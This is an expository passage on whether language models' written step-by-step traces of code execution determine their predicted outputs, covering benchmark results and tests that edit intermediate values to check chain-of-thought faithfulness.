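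GPT-4 Turbo therefore answered all four questions correctly in at most 42.5% of cases, although it got 82.6% of the outputs right. In at least about 40% of cases, it gave the right output but made a mistake about the steps. The 40% is approximate because the researchers counted outputs per test and the other answers per question.

This doesn't show that the models reached right outputs through wrong steps, since they answered each question from a fresh prompt. A model that uses a shortcut algorithm would also predict the output without computing the program's states. The programs come from standard benchmarks, and the one printed in the paper has a descriptive name and a comment explaining its purpose, which help a model predict the output but not which line runs next. That program looks for the largest prime factor of 15. After a line inside the loop updates the largest factor so far, the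 loop continues, because there are numbers left to try. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B answered that the function's "return" line runs next, probably because it is the next line in the code.

Chen, Li and colleagues tried written reasoning only with the smallest CodeLlama. Its accuracy at predicting the next line rose from 10.8% to 21.4% and at predicting variables from 25.1% to 33.4%, but its accuracy on outputs fell from 62.6% to 55.8%. Output accuracy seems to have fallen because writing out the steps made the model try to execute the program, which it did less well than guessing the output.

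Newer benchmarks test the steps more thoroughly. *CoRE* (2026) pairs each program with an average of 4.1 questions about points during execution, such as what a compound condition evaluates to or what happens as a loop ends. These questions make it easier to detect a correct output reached by luck, but they can't show whether the model used the steps to get its output.

### Changing what the model has written

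Finding out whether the answer depends on the steps requires changing a step, as Rahmani's experiment does with the written lines. The next values follow from the written line when it is correct and, in his example, also when the model has copied the wrong line. The model seems to execute what it has written, even where this differs from the program.

A researcher could run the corresponding test on a written value by changing it while a model traces the worked program. Suppose the model has just written that x is 4 after the second pass, and the researcher changes the 4 to a 6 and lets the model continue. If the model works from the text, it should write 3 and then 8, and answer 8. If it has already worked out or recalled the answer, it should still answer 1.

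An answer of 1 would be ambiguous, however, because the model might have ignored the steps, or it might have noticed that half of 8 isn't 6 and corrected the mistake. Correcting it would be good execution, but only what the model wrote along the way would distinguish the two cases. An answer of 8 would be much clearer, since neither the original program nor its familiar appearance leads to 8.

Researchers have designed tests of this kind for other tasks. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer, such as grading with a rubric, where the marks for each item add up to the total. It corrects a faulty rubric or alters the marks, then checks whether the model's decision changes to match.

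*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that changes one intermediate value, recomputes everything that depends on it and compares the model's answer with the new result. A control edit should leave the answer unchanged. The test covers all of a model's traces, including those that led to wrong answers. This matters for programs because a model could have answered many of the ones it gets right without writing any steps, so the steps may have little influence on those answers. The Code World Model, for instance, could answer about two thirds of CRUXEval directly.

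No one has run such a test on programs yet, so the best evidence that written values matter is indirect. The Code World Model gains almost 30 points when it writes out the lines and states, and its errors seem to carry forward. Extra tokens give a model more forward passes whatever they contain, but that wouldn't explain why the values in Rahmani's traces follow from the wrong lines the model has written. On short programs, the Code World Model's full traces are probably stepwise simulation, with each update made in the text instead of in another layer.

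### Inside a single step

Even in a perfect trace, the model has to work out each new state before writing it, and it does this in the same way as when it answers directly. To write the 4 in the trace above, it has to find the current value of x, which is two rows further up because of the dots, determine that 8 is even, choose the matching line and compute 8 // 2. The experiments in earlier sections suggest how models handle variable binding, branches and arithmetic, and they seem to do arithmetic with many approximate rules. Maimon and colleagues report that their models' main weakness is heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms. A single line of code can require such an operation, and the trace provides no intermediate steps for it.

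A model can also write steps that belong to a different program, which may be how some models reverted to familiar outputs even when they reasoned in writing. The Code World Model can write a well-formed trace of a function it hasn't seen the code for, given a description of what the function should do. This is useful for writing new code, but it means that a well-formed trace doesn't necessarily come from following the program's code.

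Full traces would at least make such errors easy to locate. The mutated slice function tests "i > start" where the usual one tests "i >= start". If start is 2, a model that reverts to the usual function will go wrong when i is 2. If it writes "i >= start" in the trace, it has replaced the line with the usual one. If it writes "i > start" but continues as though 2 were greater than 2, it has copied the line correctly but given the result of the usual test.
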